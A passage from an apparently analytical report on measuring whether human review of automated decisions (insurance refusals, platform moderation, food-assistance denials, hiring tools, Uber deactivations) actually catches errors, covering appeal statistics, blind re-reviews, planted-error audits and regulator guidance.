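Comparing insurers requires their refusal figures as well. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests per member by the share refused gives about 13 refusals per 100 members at UnitedHealth, Humana and Elevance each, although the share of requests they refused ranged from 4.2% to 12.8%. Centene refused about 36 requests per 100 members and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that were appealed, the highest rate of any insurer. One would expect this combination from a company that refuses too readily and corrects itself when challenged. Centene's members may also need more care, or care that is harder to document.

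### Who reviews a Medicare refusal, and who made it

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears the first appeal, much as the controller does under Article 22. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. There is no such automatic review for private insurers that run Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, or for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In KFF's 2025 data, Medicaid insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals and marketplace insurers 43%, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that knowing an outsider will see their refusals makes insurers review them more closely. This is plausible, but differences in the patients and treatments the three programmes cover could also explain the gap.

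Independent review could reveal some errors that insurers miss. If the outside reviewer overturns many refusals that the insurer upheld, the insurer's own reviewers have been too strict. Independent review can't show whether they have been too lenient, because nobody re-examines the refusals that the insurer reversed.

Formally, software alone doesn't make these refusals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* section, a doctor or other qualified professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows insurers to use algorithms as an aid, but not as the sole basis for refusing a hospital admission. Insurers must also reassess a patient before stopping care that follows a hospital stay, and can't stop it just because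 software predicted that the patient would have recovered by then.

Practice may differ. According to Healthcare Dive, a 2024 Senate report found that refusal rates at UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS rose steeply after they began using algorithmic tools to review requests. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over such tools. The appeal figures don't record whether software recommended a refusal, so they can't show whether practice differs. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused with the help of technology such as AI.

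In the Medicare figures, a professional was involved in the original decision, and further human review followed on request. An appeal therefore tests the combined judgement of the software and the professional who signed the refusal. Appeals mostly expose the software's errors if the professional usually accepts its recommendations, and human errors if the professional decides independently.

These patients also have help that few refused borrowers have, because the doctors who requested their treatment already hold the medical evidence and can appeal for them. Even so, nearly nine in ten refusals go unappealed. Bank customers without such help may well be less likely to appeal.

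### Disputes over online moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms moderate users' posts. Users can complain to the platform, which must not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. They can also go to court or to an independent dispute body certified under Article 21 of the Act. These bodies charge users nothing or only a nominal fee, and their decisions don't bind the platforms.

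Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favour by default.

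The Centre made 10,285 decisions. After seeing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. It decided the remaining 7,378 by default. The published reversal rate of 59% leaves out the default decisions. Counting them as wins for the user raises the rate to 88%, and counting them as uncorrected decisions lowers it to 17%. If the reviewers were right in the cases they saw, the platforms were wrong in between 17% and 88% of the disputes. This range excludes decisions that users never complained about.

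Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report a similar difference at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In 2025, User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that these disputes are worthwhile, though some of their figures reflect poorly on the system.

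The 59% also combines two kinds of dispute. More than 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed cases concerned content that a platform had left online after someone reported it, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. In these cases, a decision in favour of the person who complained goes against the person who posted. Nearly half of all reviewed cases concerned reported hate speech, and the Centre attributes part of the rise in disputes to user groups. Organised groups can pick strong cases, so 59% is a poor estimate of how often platforms get moderation wrong.

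Users whose own posts a platform had removed are more like refused applicants. The Centre overturned 52% of the removals it could review. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred out as Meta's rules require, and got the picture back in March 2026.

Losing an account can do more harm than losing a post, because users may also lose contacts, photos and income. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. The platforms determined which suspensions it could review, and they often say they can't find the content that led to a suspension. If they find it more easily where the violation was obvious, 35% understates the share of wrongful suspensions.

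### Whether a reversal reaches the user

A decision in the user's favour can have no effect. User Rights asks platforms what they did afterwards, and Eder and colleagues report that platforms ultimately treated the content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate approached 90% at TikTok and was about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users eventually got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

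This matters for the Centre's results too, since Meta's Facebook and Instagram account for about four fifths of its eligible disputes. The Centre has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. If Meta ignored the Centre's decisions as often as it ignored those of User Rights, most of the 1,714 reversals would have changed nothing for the user.

Some disputes end early because User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform when a case begins, and the platform can correct its decision at once. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, with a rate of more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. This is the DSA figure closest to Article 22 of the GDPR, because the organisation that made the decision hears the user's side and reconsiders. It doesn't show whether a person or software reconsidered the decision, or whether the platform found a mistake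 or only wanted to avoid the cost of a dispute, which platforms have to pay.

Eder and colleagues present the reversals as evidence that automated moderation needs an outside check. But the headline percentages combine decisions by software and by human moderators, so they can't show which makes more mistakes. The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures can cover decisions that nobody disputed, but each platform calculates its own.

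The dispute bodies' figures also don't show take-up, because a dispute body doesn't know how many moderation decisions its users could have contested. Platforms make so many moderation decisions that 24,000 disputes in a year can only be a tiny fraction of them. With take-up that low, the formulas above make the dispute records consistent with almost any error rate between 0% and 100%.

### Who appeals, and whether the result is fairer

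People in similar positions appeal at very different rates. According to KFF, members of Medicare Advantage plans appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS in 2024. The data are totals for each insurance contract, so they don't show whether poorer, older or sicker members appeal less often than others with the same insurer. Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, may settle more disagreements before they become appeals.

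Appeals Centre Europe received the most eligible moderation disputes from France, while Germany, the most populous EU country, came fifth. Relative to population, Belgium came first and Lithuania second. The languages in which the complaint form is available don't fully explain this pattern, because the form exists in German but not in Lithuanian. In small countries, a few active users or organisations may produce a high rate.

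Sometimes the gap between groups is too wide for appeals to close at typical rates. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. If both groups appealed at the average rate of 18% and won 95% of the time, the final refusal rates would be about 33% and 9%, and the gap would shrink from 29 points to 24. Nursing home residents would have to appeal about 81% of their refusals, with the same success rate, to bring their final refusal rate down to 9%. Part of the gap may be justified if residents already receive some of the care they request, but we can't tell how much from the appeal figures.

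Unequal take-up of appeals does more harm when one person's successful appeal raises another's bill. In an invented county with only two homes, software values each home, and the owners share a fixed property tax total in proportion to those valuations. The software overvalues the modest home and undervalues the expensive one. Only the owner of the expensive home appeals, and wins a further reduction in its valuation, which raises the other owner's bill.

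| | Modest home | Expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| True value | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Software's valuation | $120,000 | $450,000 |
| Tax before the appeal | $1,200 | $4,500 |
| Valuation after the appeal | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax after the appeal | $1,315 | $4,385 |
| Tax at the true values | $950 | $4,750 |

The appeal makes the two valuations less fair relative to each other and adds $115 to the bill of someone who never appealed. The reviewer may have acted in good faith, for example if the owner showed that the county had valued a similar home lower. A report on the appeal would list one complaint and one reversal, which looks like a success.

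To find out whether appeals make such a system fairer, an evaluator has to compare valuations with true values before and after the appeals for all homes, including those whose owners did not appeal. Sale prices are the obvious measure of true value, but they exist only for homes that have sold. The evaluator also needs to know who appealed and who won at each level of home value, to separate the effects of unequal appeal rates from those of unequal treatment by the reviewers.

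## Audits that re-decide cases or plant known errors

Appeal records leave out everyone who didn't appeal. Auditors can close this gap by choosing the cases themselves. They can have experts decide a random sample of past cases again, or add cases with known errors to the staff's work and count how many the staff catch. Both designs suit staff who see the system's output when they decide and, with some changes, reviewers who act on request.

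### Deciding a random sample again

In a blind re-review, the auditor proceeds in four steps:

1. She draws cases at random from everything the system decided, including refusals that nobody contested.
2. She removes the system's output, the staff's decision and anything that hints at either, such as the refusal letter.
3. At least two experts decide each case separately and record their verdicts before they talk to each other.
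4. She compares the system's answer and the final decision with the panel's verdict, and fills in the error table.

The second step matters because experts who know the earlier decision may shift their judgement towards it, as participants did in the Spanish experiment with witness statements.

Hiding the earlier decision from the panel is harder when the applicant requested the review, because the applicant's letter usually begins with a complaint about the refusal. The auditor can edit the letter or give the panel only the new documents, but either way the panel loses part of the applicant's account.

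Re-deciding cases works best where written rules determine the outcome, because a panel can only guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

### Refused food assistance in the United States

The American food-assistance programme SNAP has re-examined refusals in this way for decades, although not blindly. Each state must sample the cases in which it refused, suspended or ended a household's benefits, whether or not the household complained. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, a reviewer checks whether the documents in the case record support the state's reason. If they don't, the reviewer may contact the household or someone who knows its circumstances. If the reviewer still can't confirm the reason, the case counts as an error, and the state has to act on it, for example by restoring lost benefits. The eCFR's independence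 rule bars reviewers who took part in the decision, discussed it with those who did, or know the people involved.

The national error rate was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

These error rates cover the combined work of software and staff, because software does not make all of the decisions. New Mexico's reviewers check what the caseworker did and which notices the household received. To separate software errors from staff errors, a state would have to store what its software calculated before the caseworker intervened.

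They are also not rates of wrong refusals, as New Mexico's figures show. The table combines the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* for fiscal year 2024 with its *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and closures reviewed | 808 | 811 |
| Errors of any kind | 437 (54.1%) | 139 (17.1%) |
| Refusals that came too late | 274 | 14 |
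| All other errors | 163 (20.2%) | 125 (15.4%) |

The error rate fell by 37 percentage points, but almost all of the improvement came from issuing refusals on time. A late refusal harms the household by making it wait for nothing, but the refusal may still be correct. Unclear or misdirected notices also count as errors, even if the refusal was correct. If the errors listed under notices and application processing are excluded, 83 of the 811 cases in 2025 still count as errors, or about 10%. Some of those refusals may also be correct, because the reviewer tests the stated reason. If a state refuses a household for missing documents that were in the file, the case is an error even if the household earned too much to qualify. A blind panel deciding from scratch would call that refusal correct.

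How an audit treats missing cases also changes its result. New Mexico's 2024 report gives a second rate, 48.88%, which appears to count as correct 86 cases that nobody reviewed. The federal rate for the state that year was 53.56%, close to the state's rate without those cases. In 2025 the state dropped 40 of its 851 sampled cases. The error rate in the full sample was 16.3% if all 40 were correct and 21.0% if all were wrong. Reviewers may drop a case if they can't find its file, and a lost file doesn't suggest that the case was handled carefully.

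One exclusion is especially relevant to automated decisions. States check immigrants' status through a federal verification programme. If a state uses the programme properly but gets a wrong answer, the reviewer leaves the resulting refusal out of the error count. This is fair to the state, but the household has still lost its food assistance because of the wrong answer. An audit meant to show whether people are protected would have to count that refusal.

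States also have less to lose from wrong refusals than from wrong payments. eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* makes states financially liable for high payment error rates but not for errors in refusals. The payment error rate, 10.62% nationally in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026), covers only households that received benefits.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose 15% of a lender's automated refusals are wrong, and the lender wants to know whether its reviewers lower the share of wrong decisions to 12%. It could have a panel judge one random group of refusals that took effect unreviewed and another that reviewers had examined. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the lender needs

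Cases in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives about 2,030 cases in each group, or 4,060 in all. The factor 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection.

The lender needs far fewer if it scores the system and the reviewer on the same cases. Let c be the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error and i the share in which the reviewer introduces one. Then

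Cases = 7.85 × (c + i) / (c − i)²

If reviewers correct 5% of cases and make 2% wrong that were right, errors again fall by three percentage points, but about 610 cases are enough. The sample can be smaller because the panel judges each applicant's file once and uses that judgment to check both decisions, so chance differences between two groups of applicants no longer affect the comparison.

| Same cases, both decisions scored | Corrected | Introduced | Cases needed |
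|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 2% | 610 |
| Review on request, earlier lender example | 4% | 0.5% | 290 |
| Review of every refusal, earlier lender example | 12% | 8.5% | 1,310 |

In the last two rows, both reviewers reduce errors by 3.5 points. It takes over four times as many cases to evaluate the reviewer who checks every refusal, because that reviewer changes many more decisions and most of the changes cancel out. The figure of 290 is rough because a sample of that size would contain only about 13 changed decisions.

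Only about 43 of the 610 cases would contain a changed decision, and only those affect the comparison. The auditor still has to give the panel unchanged cases, because a panel that received only changed ones would know that someone had overruled the system in each. She also needs the unchanged cases to count the errors that reviewers missed. In the full sample, about 92 refusals would be wrong and reviewers would have corrected about 31 of them, so she could report that reviewers catch a third of wrong refusals, give or take ten percentage points.

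Comparing groups of applicants takes more cases. The lender would need roughly 1,200 from each group to detect that reviewers reduce errors by three percentage points more in one than in the other.

### When the panel is wrong

Panels make mistakes, and these distort the level of errors more than the difference between two decision-makers. In the earlier example, a panel that erred 5% of the time in each direction marked 370 of 2,000 refusals as wrong, or 18.5%, when the true share was 15%. If the auditor knows how often the panel errs, she can reverse the calculation:

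True share = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a panel calls 18.5% of refusals wrong, the true share of wrong refusals is (18.5% − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the share of right refusals that the panel calls wrong and b is the share of wrong refusals that it calls right. With a and b both at 5%, the true share is (18.5% − 5%) / 0.9 = 15%. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way.

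The same panel would report 15.8% for the decisions after review, when the true figure is 12%. The measured improvement is therefore 2.7 points instead of 3, and dividing by 0.9 gives the true improvement. Because the panel makes the improvement look smaller, the lender would need about 750 cases instead of 610 to detect it.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the panel's error rate. If the auditor assumes the panel errs 2% of the time in each direction, a reported wrong-refusal rate of 18.5% becomes 17.2%, and if she assumes 8%, it becomes 12.5%. The problem grows as wrong refusals get rarer. If 2% of refusals were wrong, a panel that errs 5% of the time in each direction would report 6.8%.

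SNAP has a way round this guesswork, a second review of part of the sample. eCFR's *Federal monitoring* sets a target of 160 re-checked refusals for states with large caseloads and fewer for small ones. For payment errors, the regulations then adjust the state's figure with a formula that would work for refusals too:

Corrected share = F + k × (S − s)

S is the error rate the first reviewers found in the whole sample, s the rate they found in the re-checked part, and F the rate the second reviewers found there. The slope k measures how closely the second reviewers' findings follow the first reviewers'. Suppose a panel calls 111 of 600 refusals wrong (18.5%). Senior experts re-check 160 of these refusals, of which the panel had called 32 wrong (20%). They confirm 25 of the 32 and find one more error among the other 128, for a total of 26 errors (16.25%). The slope is 25/32 − 1/128, or about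 0.77, and the corrected share is 16.25% − 0.77 × (20% − 18.5%), or about 15.1%. The auditor needs to trust the senior experts but doesn't have to assume an error rate for the panel.

Disagreement between experts also gives a clue to their accuracy. If two experts each err in 5% of cases, independently, they will disagree in 9.5%. Majority decisions by three such experts would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are. The problem is worse if they share a weakness with the reviewers whose work they are judging. If a forged payslip would deceive both, the reviewer's mistake will be recorded in the audit as a correction.

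Experts sometimes disagree because the rule is unclear, and a casting vote would hide that. The auditor can leave such cases unresolved and calculate a range for the net effect. If the panel finds 26 corrections and 9 introduced errors among 43 changed decisions, and can't settle the other 8, the net effect is between 9 and 25 corrections.

If a state disagrees with the federal re-check of a SNAP case, an arbitrator who took no part in the re-check decides within 20 days. Only the state can ask for arbitration, and it has little reason to contest a federal mistake that lowers its error rate. The household has no say, so arbitration probably removes more of the mistakes that raise a state's error rate than of those that lower it.

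### Known errors in the reviewer's queue

Airport security staff look for weapons in X-ray images of bags that hardly ever contain one. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists this rarity among the difficulties of the job. The rarity also makes performance hard to judge, because on an ordinary day a screener who would miss every weapon has the same record as one who would miss none.

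Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The airport knows the threat is there, so it can tell whether the screener noticed it. Many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

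A lender could do the same with invented applications that the system appears to have wrongly refused. Unlike a log of overrides, the test shows what share of errors the reviewers miss. It can also help estimate the number of real errors. In the earlier example, the reviewer who examined every refusal corrected 240 wrong ones. If she also caught 80 of 100 planted errors, and these were as hard to spot as real ones, her 240 corrections were 80% of all wrong refusals, so there were 300 and she missed 60. If the planted errors were easier to spot and she caught only 60% of the real ones, there were 400 and she missed 160.

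The result depends on where the planted errors come from. Errors that came to light through complaints were perhaps easier to prove than most. A test made up only of errors that reviewers missed and a panel found later would be too hard, because a reviewer has already missed each one. The fairest source is probably a random sample of all the errors found in a blind re-review. The lender must also plant correct refusals, or a reviewer who reverses everything would get a perfect score.

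About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a team's detection rate to within ten points, and about 150 for each team are enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 75%. An individual's rate is much harder to estimate. If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, his true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Airport software can add images of weapons to the X-rays of any number of bags, but a loan officer who decides 15 applications a day can't review many fictitious ones.

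Organisations that review automated decisions don't seem to have published results from tests like this. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" as an option to consider. Reviewers who disagree with an AI system receive deliberately misleading information, which tests whether they can defend a correct override as well as make one. The guidance also lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations, including a documented sampling method and sample size, a target accuracy rate and a log of overrides with reasons. These would supply much of what a blind re-review needs.

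### Reviewers who know about the test

In a re-review, the auditor can draw the sample after the decisions have taken effect, so staff can't treat the sampled cases differently. Reviewers can spot planted cases while they work. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios, which could make the method less effective. Invented loan applicants may have addresses that don't exist or suspiciously tidy bank statements. If a reviewer recognises a quarter of the planted cases as fakes and catches 40% of the rest, the lender will measure a detection rate of 55%, although she catches only 40% of real errors.

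Planting errors can also change how well people work. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to improve detection, because screeners who rarely see a weapon get worse at noticing one. If 10 in every 1,000 of a system's recommendations to loan officers are wrong and the lender adds 20 planted errors, the share of recommendations they see that are wrong rises from 1% to about 3%. The officers may become more alert, which helps applicants while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate then doesn't show how many errors they would catch without it.

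### Planting errors without harming anyone

A wrong decision on an invented case harms no one, provided that someone removes the case before the decision takes effect. Otherwise, a fictional job candidate could take a real one's interview slot, or a fictional benefit claim could lead to a payment. Invented cases also take time to process, so if they make up 2% of a queue, the people behind them wait a little longer, which matters more for housing benefit than for a car loan.

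Planting a false score in a real person's file is much harder to justify. The software fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental test of this kind. An agency that created false flags on purpose would be responsible for every needless investigation that followed. The admissions experiment avoided this problem by using two equally accurate models.

An employer can avoid deceiving reviewers about the use of planted cases by telling them that some files are tests, without saying which. If it disciplines reviewers for missing planted refusals, they will probably reverse more decisions to be safe, including correct ones, and they may look for fakes instead of examining the evidence.

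When a human reviews a decision only on request, the invented applicant has to ask for the review. The lender, or a regulator with the lender's consent, can submit an application that the system will wrongly refuse, then follow the instructions in the refusal letter and send proof of the mistake. Besides testing the reviewer's judgement, the auditor learns whether the form works, how many weeks the answer takes, and whether the reply deals with the proof. But the person posing as the applicant knows the rules, has the documents ready and is paid to persist, so the test can't show how many real applicants would give up.

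## Records, inspections and court cases

An inspector who follows up a complaint about automated decisions usually starts with the organisation's records, which show, for example, when an employee opened a file, what the system recommended and what the employee decided. From these she can often tell when nobody really reviewed a decision. She can't tell whether reviews leave people better off, because the records don't include a reference verdict, and she can't always have a panel decide hundreds of cases again to get one.

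Most of the guidance and cases below concern people who take part before the decision, but an organisation can keep the same records for reviews on request.

### What an inspector can rule out

| Record | No real review took place if | What a good record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The employee had less time than it takes to read the file | Whether the employee noticed the error |
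| Override rate | Staff changed nothing while the system was making many known errors | Whether the changes were right |
| Information used | The employee never opened the applicant's documents | Whether the employee understood them |
| Power to change the result | The software accepts no other answer, or managers forbid one | Whether the employee uses the power well |
| Reasons given | Every file contains the same sentence | Whether the reason was sound, or the real one |

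Time is the easiest to check. The AEPD describes an employee who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, or 21 pages a minute. An inspector who knows the caseload and the working hours can conclude that this employee doesn't read the reports, without looking at any decisions. But spending longer doesn't prove that a review was careful. The recorded time may include phone calls, and someone can study a credit file for half an hour without noticing that a debt on it is out of date. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the right amount of time depends on the context. It suggests going through the process several times with staff, using invented files if necessary, to estimate how long a review usually takes.

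An employee who sees only the data the system used will rarely find a mistake in them. The Dutch authority gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, but an employee who can check other sources or phone the person can find out why it is empty.

Some people who appear to oversee a decision have no power over it. After Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Others have formal power but cannot use it in practice. The Dutch authority gives the hypothetical example of a manager who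 sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change the entry.

Written reasons can show that review has become routine if the same phrases recur in every file. Besides the log of overrides mentioned earlier, the ICO lists a fuller log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered. The fuller log is more useful to an inspector because, if staff have to explain themselves only when they overrule the system, agreeing is less work and there is no explanation on file for the cases in which they missed an error.

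### What regulators ask organisations to measure

The Dutch authority consulted on its draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance that July. The draft suggests monitoring how often staff overrule the algorithm, as a starting point for further investigation. It also includes questions about the usual time per case, the number of cases per day and any daily minimum, and recommends planting misleading data and counting complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. The final version still includes monitoring through measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Both versions mainly concern human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22, although the authority notes in the draft that the same points are relevant to reviews on request.

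The draft suggests that an organisation have staff decide some cases before the algorithm does and then compare the answers, which comes close to a comparison with the automated baseline. Suppose loan officers do this for 400 applications and disagree with the system on 48. The bank then knows how often they disagree, but not who was right. If a panel decides the 48 disputed files and sides with the officers on 30, the officers alone would make 12 fewer errors than the system, or 3 per 100 applications. Any errors in the other 352 files are shared, so they don't affect the difference. The draft doesn't mention using a panel, and even with one the bank would know only how officers do without the system's output, not how they do with it.

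The draft also suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm selected for a closer look, so that staff can't blindly trust the selection. If staff didn't know who was chosen at random, and found a problem with 15% of the selected people and 12% of the random ones, the algorithm would be hardly better than choosing at random. This tests the system more than its reviewers, and it exposes some people to a check they would otherwise have avoided.

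The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To show this impact, an organisation would have to compare outcomes with and without the human. The EDPS's list of audit topics covers how uncritically staff rely on the system, when they see its output, whether the interface helps them, and how the organisation trains them, but not this comparison.

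In Britain, the ICO's audit toolkit includes sampled accuracy tests and an optional search for errors that reviewers introduce. An organisation that did both would have two of the three figures it needs to calculate its reviewers' net effect, but the toolkit doesn't ask it to count the third, the errors that reviewers correct. In March, after British law changed, the ICO published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its conditions for human involvement, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, are close to those in the European guidelines and likewise don't measure what a review achieves.

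| Regulator | What organisations should check | Comparison with the automated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025 draft | Overrides, time, caseload, complaints, planted errors | Partial: staff's own answers against the algorithm's, without a verdict on who was right |
| EDPS | Reliance on the system, timing of its output, interface, training | Implied by its definition of effective oversight, but not among its audit topics |
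| AEPD | Authority, training, independence, information, time | None |
| ICO, audit toolkit | Override log, caseload, accuracy of the system | Partial: the system's errors, but not those that reviewers correct |

### Hiring managers who skip the low scores

On 31 March 2026 the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. In the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO explains that most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, and required managers to look at the scores and choose who went through to the next round. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the applications rated green, glances at the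 red ones and rejects them.

The regulator regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. The same hiring round can therefore produce human decisions for the successful candidates and automated decisions for the rejected ones. An employer that doesn't realise this may give the rejected candidates no way to contest the decision.

An average review time can hide large differences between candidates. Suppose a manager has 100 applications and spends six minutes on each of 20 green ones, two minutes on each of 30 amber ones and five seconds on each of 50 red ones. The average is almost two minutes, which may look reasonable to an inspector, although half the candidates got only five seconds. Override rates can mislead in the same way. If the manager often turns down green candidates after reading their answers, the overall rate will look adequate even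 if the manager rejects every red candidate on the score alone. Inspectors should therefore ask for separate figures for each recommendation the system can make.

A lack of records is a problem for the organisation too. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority wrote to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, about its automated selection of people as risks. According to the Belastingdienst's response, one concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. The difference matters greatly to the people selected, but an inspector can't tell which is true without records.

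### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch authority's largest case of this kind concerned decisions that, by its account, involved no human at all. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the findings, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or ratings that were too low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. The case began in France, with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

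Uber has appealed and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review (Sterling 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The regulator says that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated such decisions, and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), the company said that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated systems alone. This would suggest that it once did, but the wording may be a loose paraphrase. A log of who decided each case, and what they looked at before deciding, would help to settle the matter. Neither side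 has published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

Uber would have broken the rule even if its software had been right about every driver. The regulator calculated the fine as a share of Uber's turnover, about 1.85% according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so its size doesn't measure the harm either. The same article notes that the regulator has not published how many drivers the deactivations affected. To find out how many a human check would have protected, one would also need to know how many had really cheated or deserved their ratings.

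An evaluator might get a rough answer from Uber's own records. Suppose the software suspended 1,000 drivers on suspicion of fraud, and staff reinstated 700 of them after two days. If staff were right, those 700 drivers lost 1,400 days of work because the human check came after the suspension. If the same check had come first, they would have lost none, but the other 300 would have kept overcharging passengers for two more days. The regulator says Uber has since changed its practices, so an evaluator could also compare deactivations before and after the change, as long as the software and the rating thresholds stayed the same.

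### When staff almost never overrule the system

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they got. Client advisers could change it but rarely did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drawing on research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, attributes this partly to fear. According to the advisers' handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

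The override log in Poland therefore seems to have discouraged overrides. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can have this effect, and recommends teaching staff in training that they can reject a result without negative consequences. It also cites an Austrian ruling that controllers must train and instruct staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Training materials may give inspectors better evidence of what staff felt free to do than the formal rules do.

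This evidence makes rubber-stamping the most likely explanation for the Polish advisers' behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people the algorithm put in the wrong category. If the algorithm had sorted nearly everyone correctly, even advisers who weren't afraid to overrule it would have changed few results.

A very low override rate does show that the humans made little difference. Suppose loan officers check 2,000 proposed refusals and overrule 20, or 1%. They corrected at most 20 errors and introduced at most 20. How serious this is depends on how many of the proposed refusals were wrong.

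| Wrong refusals by the system | Most the officers can have corrected | Fewest wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 300 | 20 | 280 |

If 300 of the refusals were wrong, the officers' 20 changes corrected at most one in fifteen of them. If only 10 were wrong, at least half of the changes were mistakes, so the officers can't have reduced the number of errors. In general, the share of the system's errors that staff correct can't be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate.

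The same reasoning applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, and the EDPS observes that this could reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independence. If 20% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers corrected at most a quarter of those errors. If only 2% were wrong, at least three in five of the recommendations they didn't follow were correct. To interpret the 95%, an inspector needs an error rate from another source, such as a blind re-review.

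The British regulator took a similar view in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Agreement alone doesn't make decisions solely automated, so an organisation with an accurate system can defend a low override rate with evidence of real assessment. It shouldn't set a minimum override rate, because staff could meet it by changing decisions at random.

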